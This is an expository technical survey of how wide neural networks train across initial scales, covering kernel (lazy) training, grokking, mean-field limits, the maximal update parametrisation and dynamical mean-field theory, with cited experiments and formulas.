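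The critical regime is still hard to describe simply. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, suggest that this is because its equations have to cover kernel training, active training and everything in between. For two-layer linear networks, Tu and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamentally different third regime. A singular value of A trains as in the kernel regime while it is below σ²w and actively once it is above. Since σ²w = w^(1−γ), this threshold is 1 at every width when γ = 1, and a single network can have singular values on both sides of it.

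### Speed against low rank

Kernel training is fast but has no low-rank bias, while saddle-to-saddle training finds low-rank solutions but takes a time that goes to infinity with the width. Counting steps instead of time removes part of this difference in speed but not the plateau, as in the one-input network. By the estimate above, the number of steps at L = 4 and γ = 2 grows in proportion to the width.

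Long plateaus also make it hard to decide when to stop training. Wendin and Altafini warn that gradient descent may slow down so much near a non-strict saddle that training ends prematurely. In a matrix-completion task, if training stops on the first plateau, the network still predicts almost zero everywhere and the small initial weights have brought no benefit.

The wait is much shorter when γ is only slightly above 1 than when γ = 2. At depth 4 and width 1000, the estimated wait is four times as long at γ = 1.2 as at γ = 1, and a thousand times as long at γ = 2. But the low-rank bias may be weaker when γ is close to 1, because the transition is gradual at finite width. Tu and colleagues measured this trade-off in two-layer networks trained to recover a low-rank matrix from noisy entries. Moving further from the kernel boundary lowered their theoretical bound on the test error, but the networks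 needed more steps to reach their best result.

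## Nonlinear networks with a large initial scale: training with a fixed kernel

In a deep linear network, training with a constant NTK gives the same result as adjusting the learned matrix directly. A nonlinear network with a constant NTK can also learn nonlinear functions, because its features, the gradients ∇_θ f(x) at the start of training, are nonlinear in x. It can fit almost any training set, but how well it predicts new examples still depends on the initial kernel.

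### Why the kernel freezes as the width grows

Consider a two-layer network with the multiplier 1/√w, the counterpart of γ = 1/2:

f(x) = (1/√w) Σ_i a_i φ(b_i·x).

Neuron i has the input weights b_i and the output weight a_i. All weights start with variance 1, and the inputs have length 1. The derivative of f with respect to a_i is φ(b_i·x)/√w, and the derivative with respect to b_i is a_i φ′(b_i·x) x/√w. The NTK is therefore an average over neurons:

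K(x, x′) = (1/w) Σ_i [φ(b_i·x) φ(b_i·x′) + a_i² φ′(b_i·x) φ′(b_i·x′) x·x′].

By the law of large numbers, this average hardly varies between random draws when w is large.

During training, each weight changes at a rate of about 1/√w times the current errors. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the errors accumulated over a fixed training time are bounded, and no weight moves by more than order 1/√w. At width 10,000, a weight that starts near 1 moves by about 0.01.

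The output still changes by order one. Moving one neuron's weights by 1/√w changes its term in f by about 1/w, since the multiplier adds another factor of 1/√w. Gradient flow moves all the neurons in directions that reduce the same errors, so the w changes add up instead of cancelling.

The second-order term behaves differently. The second derivatives of f are of order 1/√w and connect only weights of the same neuron. Multiplied by the square of a move of order 1/√w, they give w^(−3/2) per neuron and at most w^(−1/2) in total. In the limit only the first-order term remains, and the network trains like its linearisation

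f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The kernel freezes for the same reason, because each term in the average changes by at most order 1/√w.

The proof by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler for any depth lets the hidden layers grow one after another and covers a fixed training time and a φ with a bounded second derivative. In a deep network, a weight between two hidden layers moves by only about 1/w, but w such weights feed each neuron, so the neuron's input changes by about 1/√w. The limiting kernel follows from a recursion over the layers. Without biases, it reads

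K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = K_ℓ(x, x′)·S′_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) + S_(ℓ+1)(x, x′).

S_(ℓ+1) is the covariance of the outputs at x and x′ over random initial weights, S′_(ℓ+1) is the average product of the slopes of φ at the two inputs, and K_1 = S_1 = x·x′/n₀. The last term comes from training the top matrix, and the product comes from training the matrices below it. The lower layers therefore contribute to learning even though no single neuron changes noticeably.

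Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler examined how the kernel changes at finite width by training ReLU networks of depth 4, with ten random initializations at each of two widths. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster. Jacot et al. attribute this to the kernel's growth, since a larger kernel has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

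### Exponential decay and kernel regression

With a constant kernel, the training errors are r(t) = e^(−tK) r(0), so the squared loss is

ℒ(t) = ½ Σ_k c_k² e^(−2κ_k t),

where κ_k are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and c_k the components of r(0) along its eigenvectors.

The rates can differ greatly. Using 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found that, for a loss averaged over the images, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error along the first eigenvector, which is almost the same for every image, halves in about 15 time units, while an error along the second takes about 640. A loss curve can therefore become very flat without a saddle nearby, because the remaining errors lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

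The same equation determines the predictions for new inputs. Let k(x) be the vector of kernel values K(x, x_i) between a new input and the training inputs. The output at x changes at the rate −k(x)·r(t), and integrating e^(−tK) over all times gives K⁻¹ if all the eigenvalues are positive. Training therefore ends at

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where y and f₀ on the right are the vectors of targets and initial outputs on the training set. If the initial output is zero, this is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. A random initial function adds noise that vanishes at the training points but not between them. For inputs of equal length and a non-polynomial φ, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel are positive, so the network fits any set of distinct training points.

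### Lazy training at any width

The argument above used width only to make the second-order term small, and a large output multiplier can do the same. Chizat and colleagues derived a condition for this that applies to almost any differentiable model. They compared two relative changes in one small gradient step, that of the loss and that of the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the derivatives change. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is

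‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives at the start. An output multiplier α multiplies both derivatives by α. If the initial error stays bounded, the left side falls as 1/α.

In the one-input linear network, ‖D²f‖ = 1 and ‖Df‖² is the kernel K ≈ 2σ²w. If the initial output is zero, the left side of this condition is therefore y/(2σ²w), which is half the inverse of the ratio σ²w/y that determined that network's regime. At width 10,000 and y = 1, the left side equals 0.005 for γ = 1/2, 0.5 for γ = 1 and 5,000 for γ = 2.

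For two-layer networks whose multiplier α depends on the width w, Chizat and colleagues bounded the expected value of the left side by a constant times (w^(−1/2) + 1/(wα)). This bound goes to zero as w grows if α shrinks more slowly than 1/w. A similar range of layerwise scalings leads to a constant kernel in deep networks.

Their theorems also bound how far training strays from the linearised path when the initial output is zero. Over a fixed time, with the loss divided by α² so that training speeds are comparable, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by order 1/α. For the squared loss, the general bound on this difference grows with the square of the number of steps. Under two more conditions, a bound holds for all times, and the network stays in the kernel regime throughout training if α is large enough. The loss must be strongly convex, as the squared loss is, and the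 network must have enough parameters for its linearisation to fit every training set.

### Functions and images that fixed kernels learn poorly

A kernel can represent a function and still need many examples to learn it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier results for polynomials of degree k in n₀ inputs. Regression with the initial NTK needs about n₀^k examples, while two-layer networks that learn features can learn some high-degree polynomials from a number of examples proportional to n₀. For a quadratic target with 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples for the kernel and 100 for feature learning, ignoring constants.

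A target such as ½(β·x)² shows where the difference comes from. This target depends on the input only through one direction β, which has n₀ unknown entries. A network with random initial weights has no preferred direction, so its initial kernel treats all roughly n₀²/2 independent quadratic functions alike, and the examples have to determine the coefficient of each one. If the weights can move, they can turn towards β, which leaves far fewer quantities to learn.

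Chizat and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They widened two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and trained each normally and with α = 10⁷. After the lazy runs, those with α = 10⁷, every ReLU neuron still responded to the same inputs as at the start, which confirmed that the networks had stayed close to their linearisations. The table also includes results they quote for two methods with fixed features.

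| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Prior features | – | 82.3% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |

A fixed kernel loses less accuracy than the gap of 28 to 34 points between normal and lazy training suggests. The lazy networks did not fit their training images, although they had enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that many eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding errors hardly decay. They also cite a linearised convolutional network with a more suitable architecture that reached 77.4% accuracy. The best fixed features in the table are only 5 to 7 points behind the normally trained networks, which had the advantage of also training on randomly altered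 copies of the images. In a smaller experiment that avoids the conditioning problem, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 50 on 1,000 outputs of a three-neuron network with 100 inputs. The test loss rose with the initial scale, even when they used only the lowest test loss from each run.

These measurements date from 2019, but more recent work reaches the same overall judgement. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that predictions from linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a network needs, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes practical networks as often far from the kernel limit. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to linear in their weights during this stage. That does not make random features adequate,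 because the kernel in fine-tuning comes from pretrained weights, which already contain what the model learned before.

### Leaving the regime late

The guarantee no longer holds for all times if the loss is not strongly convex, if something other than the training error moves the weights, or if α is only moderately large. In these cases, a network can start in the kernel regime and leave it after fitting the training data.

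Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It has no minimum at finite outputs, so the weights keep growing even when every training example is classified correctly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) cites proofs that networks such as ReLU networks without biases always end up in the feature-learning regime under such losses, but this can take very long. Reaching a loss of δ requires outputs of about ln(1/δ), and outputs of this size require the weights to move substantially only when ln(1/δ) is comparable to α. Since the loss falls roughly as 1/t late in training, the time needed to leave the kernel regime grows about exponentially with α.

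Weight decay adds the term ½λ|θ|² to the loss. Boursier and colleagues proved that for small λ, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay to a set of solutions and then, at times of order 1/λ, drifts along this set towards smaller weights. Their theorem assumes that this path stays bounded, which excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly. The theorem covers only the weights, and whether the test error falls during the drift depends on the task.

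The one-input linear network again gives an explicit formula. With weight decay, the product |a + b|·|a − b| is no longer constant but shrinks as e^(−2λt). The kernel becomes

K ≈ 2√(f² + σ⁴w² e^(−4λt)),

as if the initial variance were steadily falling. A network with width 10,000 and γ = 1/2 starts with σ²w = 100. After a time of 2.3/λ this has fallen to 1, the value for γ = 1, and the kernel has shrunk from 200 to about 2.8 while the output has stayed close to the target.

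Random errors in the targets have a similar effect. Suppose each step trains on y + s or y − s, chosen at random, instead of y. The error then never goes to zero, so finite steps keep shrinking the product of lengths. Once the network has fitted y, the product shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²s² per step, which is equivalent to weight decay with λ = ηs²/2. For η = 0.001 and s = 1, reducing σ²w from 100 to 1 takes about 4.6 million steps, while reaching half the target takes three or four.

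In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for many inputs. In their theorem, all neurons leave the lazy regime after 384√(ln w)/(s²η²√w) steps. This time falls with the width because their definition of laziness becomes stricter, allowing each neuron's input weights to move by at most 1/√w. At the same rate of shrinking, the weights take on the order of 1/(s²η²) steps to lose a fixed fraction of their length at any width, so the theorem doesn't imply that wide networks lose their kernel sooner. In an experiment with a deep convolutional network and 64 CIFAR-10 images, training without label noise followed the linearised model, while training with label noise departed from it and reduced the norm of the first layer. The experiment used so few images because the NTK is computationally demanding.

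### Grokking

A network that leaves the kernel regime late should show grokking, the delayed success on new data that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 for small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues proposed that the network first fits the training set with its initial kernel and only later learns the features it needs for new examples.

They tested this on the quadratic target ½(β·x)². Their network averages w neurons with input weights v_i and multiplies the result by α:

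f(x) = (α/w) Σ_i φ(v_i·x), φ(h) = h + (ρ/2)h².

The number of examples lies between n₀ and n₀², enough for a network that learns features but too few for one that keeps its initial kernel. Training uses plain gradient descent on the squared loss without weight decay. The learning rate is proportional to 1/α², so training starts at the same speed for every α.

The output depends on only two averages over the neurons, the mean weight vector v̄ and the matrix M, the mean of v_i v_iᵀ:

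f(x) = α v̄·x + (αρ/2) xᵀMx.

For inputs with variance 1/n₀, the initial kernel has the eigenvalue 1/n₀ for linear functions and 2ρ²/n₀² for quadratic ones. (Kumar and colleagues print ρ instead of ρ², but their formula for the kernel gives the square.) The network therefore first fits the training data with a linear function. The target has no linear part, so this fit does not help on new inputs, and the test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, M began to grow in the direction of β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell.

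Two parameters, α and ρ, controlled the delay. A larger α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it. In the limit of large α, the test loss stayed high, as expected from regression with a poor kernel. A smaller ρ, which makes the initial kernel less suited to the task, also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. Kumar and colleagues also replaced the targets with eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. The network generalised immediately for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, after a delay for the 70th, and never for the 100th.

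Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay and a falling weight norm. But when Kumar and colleagues trained networks without weight decay on the quadratic target and on modular arithmetic, the norm rose. They also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition by lowering α to 0.15. These results support the view that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy, although *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear.

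Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict these results. The disagreement is partly about how well the network must fit the training data before the delay counts as grokking. With the squared loss and no weight decay, the gradient vanishes once every training error is zero, so no features can form afterwards. In the quadratic experiment, the training loss was low but not zero, and the remaining errors kept changing the weights.

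A delay alone does not show that the kernel has changed. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that a linear model with fixed features can grok when trained with weight decay. If the model has more features than examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on the training outputs. Random initial weights in those directions add error to the predictions for new inputs, and only weight decay shrinks them, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. With ηλ = 0.0001, cutting their contribution to the squared test error a hundredfold takes about 23,000 steps, however quickly the model fits its training data. Xu and colleagues also proved that a small enough λ makes the delay as long as desired, given enough examples and features. They found that the training settings have a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Showing a late exit therefore requires measuring the features or the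 kernel, as in the measurements of M, and not only the loss.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured the features directly in fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: modular addition, composing permutations and computing the parity of three hidden bits. They projected the last hidden layer onto random subspaces and found the smallest dimension at which a linear classifier could separate the classes at least half the time. Better features give a smaller dimension. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall in this dimension on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before the test accuracy started to rise, so the features were already changing before grokking began.

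These results rule out a sudden switch from fixed to changing features, which Chou and colleagues call the strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account. They are compatible with a weaker version in which features change from the start but more slowly than the last layer fits the training data. A finite α implies such gradual change because the kernel then moves slowly instead of staying constant.

The challenge is more serious for handwritten digits. Ziming Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on this task by training on 1,000 images with initial weights more than four times the usual size, and Kumar and colleagues made it disappear by lowering α. Chou and colleagues found that the features in this set-up got worse before the test accuracy rose, as measured by the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer. With normal initial weights and the full training set,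 both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. The initial scale still controls the delay in this example, but the delay does not come from the features steadily improving.

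## Nonlinear networks at the critical scale: mean-field limits and maximal update

The kernel of a wide two-layer network with the output multiplier 1/√w stays fixed because each weight moves by only about 1/√w. With the smaller multiplier 1/w, the counterpart of γ = 1, the weights must move by an amount of order one to fit the data. The features then change even at infinite width, so a fixed kernel cannot describe training. For two-layer networks, an equation for the distribution of the neurons describes it instead.

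### From single neurons to their distribution

The network is

f(x) = (1/w) Σ_i a_i φ(b_i·x).

Let z_i = (a_i, b_i) stand for all the weights of neuron i, and let g(x; z) = a φ(b·x) be what a neuron with weights z contributes to the average. The loss is ½E[(f(x) − y)²], where E averages over the examples. Its gradient with respect to z_i contains a factor 1/w, so plain gradient flow would move the neurons of a wider network more slowly. A learning rate proportional to w cancels this factor and gives

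dz_i/dt = −∇Ψ(z_i), with Ψ(z) = E[(f(x) − y) g(x; z)].

All neurons move downhill on the same function Ψ, and they affect one another only through f. Since f is an average over neurons, it depends only on the density p_t(z), the share of neurons whose weights are close to z at time t. Neurons move continuously and none appear or vanish, so the density obeys a conservation law like that of a gas:

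∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(p_t ∇Ψ), with f(x) = ∫ g(x; z) p_t(z) dz.

The width does not appear in this equation. Four groups studied this limit independently in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*), Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*), Chizat and Bach (*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*), and Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where it describes particles that each respond to the average effect of all the others.

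In the function Ψ, the term −E[y g(x; z)] pulls neurons towards weights whose output correlates with the target, and the term E[f(x) g(x; z)] pushes them away from weights whose output correlates with what the network already produces.

The output is linear in the density p_t, so the squared loss is convex in p_t, although it is not convex in the weights. But Mei and colleagues point out that minimising this loss directly over densities could require removing neurons in one place and adding them in another, while gradient descent can only move them along continuous paths. Training can therefore stop at a density that is not optimal.

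Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent follows the equation if the activation is bounded, each example is used only once, the width is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, and the steps are small. Their error bound grows exponentially with training time, so it is useful only when training reaches a good solution quickly. They also compared the equation with simulations. In one, they trained a network of 800 neurons to tell apart two Gaussian clouds in 40 dimensions with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.8. Since the task is the same in every direction, the equation reduces to one for the lengths of the vectors b_i. Its solution closely matched the lengths in the network at each stage of training. In a second task, with ReLU neurons and 320 inputs, the equation also reproduced a loss curve with long flat stretches, so plateaus at the critical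 scale also occur in nonlinear networks.

The outputs follow the same kind of equation as in the kernel regime:

df(x)/dt = −E_x′[K_t(x, x′)(f(x′) − y(x′))], with K_t(x, x′) = ∫ ∇_z g(x; z)·∇_z g(x′; z) p_t(z) dz.

K_t is the NTK, adjusted for the learning rate. It is still an average over neurons, but the neurons now move by an amount of order one, so the average changes too. Using formal arguments rather than full proofs, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived how far a network of w neurons strays from this limit. Its output deviates by about 1/√w at any fixed time and, under additional conditions, by only about 1/w after times much longer than ln w. When gradients are estimated from random samples, the sample size must grow as w² to keep the final error at 1/w. Their experiments, with targets of up to 25 input dimensions, agreed with the predicted scaling.

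### When training reaches a global minimum

Chizat and Bach found conditions under which the flow cannot end at a density that is not optimal. Their theorem states that if the density converges, its limit is a global minimum of the loss over all densities. It requires:

- a smooth loss that is convex in the network's output, such as the squared or logistic loss;
- neurons whose output scales as a fixed power of all their weights, or of the output weight alone;
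- an initial density that covers all directions, for example a sphere around the origin for ReLU-type neurons.

The first two conditions ensure that training can escape a non-optimal density. Training stops when Ψ has zero gradient at every existing neuron. A global minimum also requires Ψ ≥ 0 everywhere, because adding neurons at a point where Ψ is negative would lower the loss. For a ReLU neuron, doubling all the weights multiplies g, and hence Ψ, by four. If Ψ is negative somewhere, it becomes more negative further out in the same direction, so any neuron pointing that way grows and the loss falls. The third condition ensures that such neurons exist, because continuous motion cannot open a gap in a density that surrounds the origin.

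The theorem assumes convergence instead of proving it, and gives no convergence time or sufficient number of neurons. It also requires a technical regularity condition and bounded initial weights, so as stated it does not cover Gaussian weights. The ReLU is not smooth enough for the theorem, so Chizat and Bach treat an equivalent family of networks in which each weight enters as a signed square. In their experiments, networks needed few extra neurons. When the target was produced by four ReLU neurons, training failed with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100.

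Adding random noise and weight decay removes the need for the third condition. Mei and colleagues proved that training then comes close to a global minimum in a time that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Their proof suggests that this time can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

### Scaling the layers of a deep network

Extending the 1/w multiplier to every layer of a deep network amounts to giving each matrix between two hidden layers an initial variance of 1/w². A neuron then adds up w terms of size 1/w with random signs, so the sum is only about 1/√w and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Yang and Hu (2020) note in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that such a network stays stuck at its initial function as the width grows. The usual variance of 1/w keeps the signal at order one, but its effect on training depends on how the other layers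 scale.

Yang and Hu classified all scalings in which each layer has its own powers of w for a fixed multiplier, for the initial variance and for the learning rate. Since a multiplier converts into a change of initial weights and learning rate, it is enough to give each matrix W_ℓ, with its multiplier included, an initial variance of w^(−s_ℓ) and a learning rate of ηw^(−q_ℓ). The features in the last hidden layer then change by about w^(−r) during training, where

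r = min(s_L/2, q_L) + min_(ℓ<L)(q_ℓ + [ℓ = 1]) − 1,

and the bracket is 1 for the first matrix and 0 for the others.

The formula follows from one gradient step. The error signal that reaches a hidden neuron is about as large as a last-layer weight, which is the larger of w^(−s_L/2) from the initial draw and w^(−q_L) from training. The learning rate multiplies this signal by w^(−q_ℓ). In the next forward pass, the neuron sums w aligned changes, which contributes a factor of w. The first weight matrix lacks this factor because the number of inputs is fixed.

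A scaling is stable if features and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, which requires r ≥ 0, and it is trivial if the output never changes. For stable, non-trivial scalings, Yang and Hu proved that there are only two possibilities:

- if r = 0, the features change in the limit;
- if r > 0, the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

This had to be proved, since a limit without feature learning could in principle have followed some other equation. The result rules out, for example, a limit at any scaling in which a few higher-order terms correct the kernel. Yang and Hu also showed that the initial output must vanish in every feature-learning limit, and that pretraining is useless in every kernel limit, because a new output layer does no better on pretrained features than on random ones.

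The proof assumes tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, and linear networks can violate the result. For example, training only the first matrix of a two-layer linear network changes its features but leaves its kernel fixed. The proof also assumes that the number of training steps stays constant as the width grows, so it does not conflict with the finding that a large learning rate can take networks out of the kernel regime after a time of order ln w. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimisers, which rescale the gradient of each weight. For these optimisers, the counterpart of the kernel regime follows a nonlinear version of the fixed-kernel equation.

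### Standard scaling and µP at width 1024

Among the scalings with r = 0, the maximal update parametrisation (µP) is the only one in which every matrix contributes to the change in the output as much as stability allows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) likewise explains that µP is "maximal" because a larger multiplier would make the features or their changes grow without bound.

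The table compares µP with the standard scaling, in which the initial variance is one over the number of inputs to a neuron. It gives orders of magnitude for a network with three matrices and leaves out the number of network inputs. The last five rows set η and all other constants to 1.

| Width 1024 | Standard scaling | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, first matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Initial variance, hidden matrix | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
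| Initial variance, last matrix | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 |
| Learning rate, first matrix | η/1024 | 1024η |
| Learning rate, hidden matrix | η/1024 | η |
| Learning rate, last matrix | η/1024 | η/1024 |
| Typical initial output | 1 | 0.03 |
| Change in the first hidden layer per step | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Change in the last hidden layer per step | 0.03 | 1 |
| Relative change of a hidden weight per step | 0.001 | 0.03 |
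| Exponent r | 1/2 | 0 |

The hidden matrix has the same initial variance in both columns, yet the standard network approaches a kernel limit and the µP network does not. The difference comes from the last matrix and the learning rates. Suppose a step changes all 1024 neurons of the last hidden layer by about 1, each in the direction that reduces the error. Under the standard scaling, the last-layer weights are about 1/32 in size, and because the changes are aligned with these weights, the output changes by about 1024/32 = 32. To keep the output bounded, the learning rate must be small enough that the neurons change by only about 1/32. In µP the last-layer weights are 32 times smaller, so all neurons can change by about 1 while the output also changes by about 1.

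This problem does not appear in the initial output. Before training, the neurons and the last-layer weights are independent, so their 1024 products have random signs and largely cancel. After one step, the neurons and weights are correlated, so the products add up.

Reducing the last matrix is enough for r = 0, but the first hidden layer would still change by only about 1/w per step. µP therefore raises the learning rate of the first matrix by a factor of w.

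The change in individual weights is still a poor indicator of the regime. In µP a hidden weight changes by only 3% per step, and this percentage shrinks as the width grows. The changes still matter because they are coordinated. For each example, they form a rank-one matrix whose singular value is about 1, compared with about 2 for the largest singular value of the random initial matrix.

To see how µP corresponds to γ = 1, one can write its multipliers separately:

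f(x) = (1/√w) ω_L φ(ω_(L−1) … φ(√w ω_1 x)).

All the trained matrices ω_ℓ then have the same initial variance, 1/w, and the same learning rate. In a ReLU network without biases, the factor √w passes through every layer and cancels against 1/√w, as in the linear networks for which Jacot and colleagues showed the equivalence. This leaves an ordinary network with σ² = 1/w in every layer, including the first. The standard scaling has a different learning rate and a first matrix whose variance does not shrink with the width. With tanh the factors do not cancel. If all variances were 1/w, the inputs to the first hidden layer would shrink as 1/√w and tanh would act as a linear function there at first, whereas µP keeps these inputs at order one.

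### What makes the scale critical

Yang and Hu's theorem classifies scalings by their power of the width and ignores constant factors. At γ = 1 the variance is σ² = c/w, and the constant c can still change how a network behaves at any width. For example, the linear network with one input and one output has the kernel K ≈ 2√(f² + c²). With c = 10, the kernel grows only from 20 to 20.1 as the output f rises from 0 to 1, so the network is nearly in the kernel regime. With c = 0.1, the network starts close to the saddle, and its kernel grows from 0.2 to 2.01 over the same change in output.

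In nonlinear networks the constant can determine whether training succeeds. Mei and colleagues repeated the task with two Gaussian clouds, this time with an activation that first falls and then rises. They trained 800 neurons twice, with initial weights four times as large in one run as in the other. One run reached a small error while the other's error stayed large, and the equation for the density predicted both outcomes.

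At γ = 1, the initial kernel and its change are of the same order, so the equations for the limit have to cover both kinds of behaviour, which makes them hard to solve.

A second difficulty is that the network's current outputs no longer determine how they change at the next step. In the kernel limit they do, given the targets and the fixed kernel. Yang and Hu give a counterexample for the critical scale. A freshly initialised µP network outputs zero everywhere in the limit and starts learning at the first step. A ReLU network whose neurons are all inactive also outputs zero everywhere, but its gradient is zero, so it never changes.

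Two-layer linear networks are an exception. Suppose each neuron starts with two independent standard Gaussian numbers, u as its output weight and v as its input weight. During training, its weights have the form Au + Bv and Cu + Dv, with the same four coefficients for every neuron. Yang and Hu derived that an infinitely wide network outputs (AC + BD)x, and that gradient descent changes the coefficients exactly as if they were the weights of a network of width 2, starting from A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. The infinitely wide network is therefore as easy to train as one with two neurons. With more inputs and outputs, the equivalent width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. In a nonlinear network, the neurons do not share such coefficients, so one has to follow the whole distribution of their weights.

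### Dynamical mean-field theory

The distribution equation is not enough for a deep network, because each neuron receives signals through a large random matrix that stays in use throughout training. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets, handles this by tracking one typical neuron per layer and replacing all the others with their statistical effect on it.

The part of a neuron's input that passes through the initial random weights is a sum of w terms. In the limit it takes the form

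h(t) = u(t) + Σ_(s<t) R(t, s) e(s).

The first term, u(t), is a random Gaussian signal. Its correlation between two training steps, or between two examples, equals the average product of the corresponding outputs in the layer below. The second term is feedback. The neuron's error signal e(s) at an earlier step s passed down through the same matrix and changed the neurons below, and their changed outputs now return to the neuron. The response function R(t, s) measures the strength of this feedback. Weight changes during training add a third term, which depends on the neuron's earlier error signals and on the same correlations.

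The correlations and responses are averages over neurons, but the neurons' behaviour also depends on these averages. One can solve for the averages by guessing them, simulating many independent neurons that receive the resulting signals, computing new averages from these neurons, and repeating until the averages stop changing. In the kernel limit, the echo and the learned term vanish and the correlations keep their initial values.

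The method replaces an infinite network with a finite but often large calculation. With 100 training examples and 1,000 steps, each layer has a matrix of correlations between 100,000 combinations of example and step, which has 10 billion entries. The kernel limit needs a single 100 × 100 matrix.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) used the theory to predict the singular values of hidden weight matrices. The singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous range, called the bulk. According to the theory, training a very wide µP network leaves the bulk in place, while a few singular values grow and separate from it. These outliers contain what the network has learned. In a tanh network with four weight matrices, trained on a target that depends on a single direction among ten inputs, the theory correctly predicted the changing correlations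 and the growth of the outliers.

### Finite networks compared with the limit

The simplest prediction is that the largest stable learning rate should fall as 1/w under the standard scaling and stay constant in µP. Yang and Hu confirmed this by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers at several widths on CIFAR-10. Under the standard scaling, increasing the width from 64 to 1024 therefore lowers the maximum learning rate by a factor of 16. In µP, a learning rate tuned on a small network can be used for a large one.

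A constant upper limit does not by itself explain why the best learning rate also carries over between widths. Lauditi and colleagues connect this carryover to the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, which limits the stable learning rate and grows as the network learns. In their deep linear networks, this growth was nearly the same at every width in µP but depended strongly on width under the scaling of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. They think there is still no complete explanation for networks whose best learning rate does not depend on width even though their loss clearly does.

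Yang and Hu also compared finite networks with the exact limit on two practical tasks. In Word2Vec, a network learns vectors for words from the words around them, and the vectors are then tested on completing analogies. In the second task, a network learns to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples of each. On both tasks, infinitely wide µP networks did better than kernel methods and finite networks, and the finite networks approached them as the width grew. The Word2Vec vectors also separated US cities from states more clearly in wider networks, while those from the kernel limit were essentially random. These comparisons used linear networks with one hidden layer, for which the limit is easy to compute, so they are weak evidence about deep nonlinear networks.

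Weight spectra provide evidence from deeper networks. Lauditi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with widths from 256 to 2048 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the singular values of a hidden layer at several points in training. The bulk of the singular values stayed in place, and a few outliers grew similarly at all widths, even at 256. This did not hold for image classification with many classes or for language models, where training reshaped the bulk itself. The infinite-width theory assumes that the numbers of examples, steps and outputs stay fixed as the width grows. Large language models violate this assumption because they have many possible outputs and train on very large amounts of data. In a simplified linear model with many outputs, the edge of the spectrum still stopped changing with width once the networks were wide enough, so training may be consistent across widths even when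 it changes more than a few outliers.

Long training can also take a network away from the mean-field limit. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a two-layer network with the multiplier 1/w and noisy targets that depend on a single direction of the input. They let the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of weights, and applied dynamical mean-field theory to an approximation that treats the network's errors as Gaussian random functions. At times of order one, the network learns the relevant direction, and its training and test errors fall together. The training error then falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant. The network starts to fit the noise only at times of order w, so a network four times as wide, trained on proportionally more examples, begins to overfit about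 four times later.

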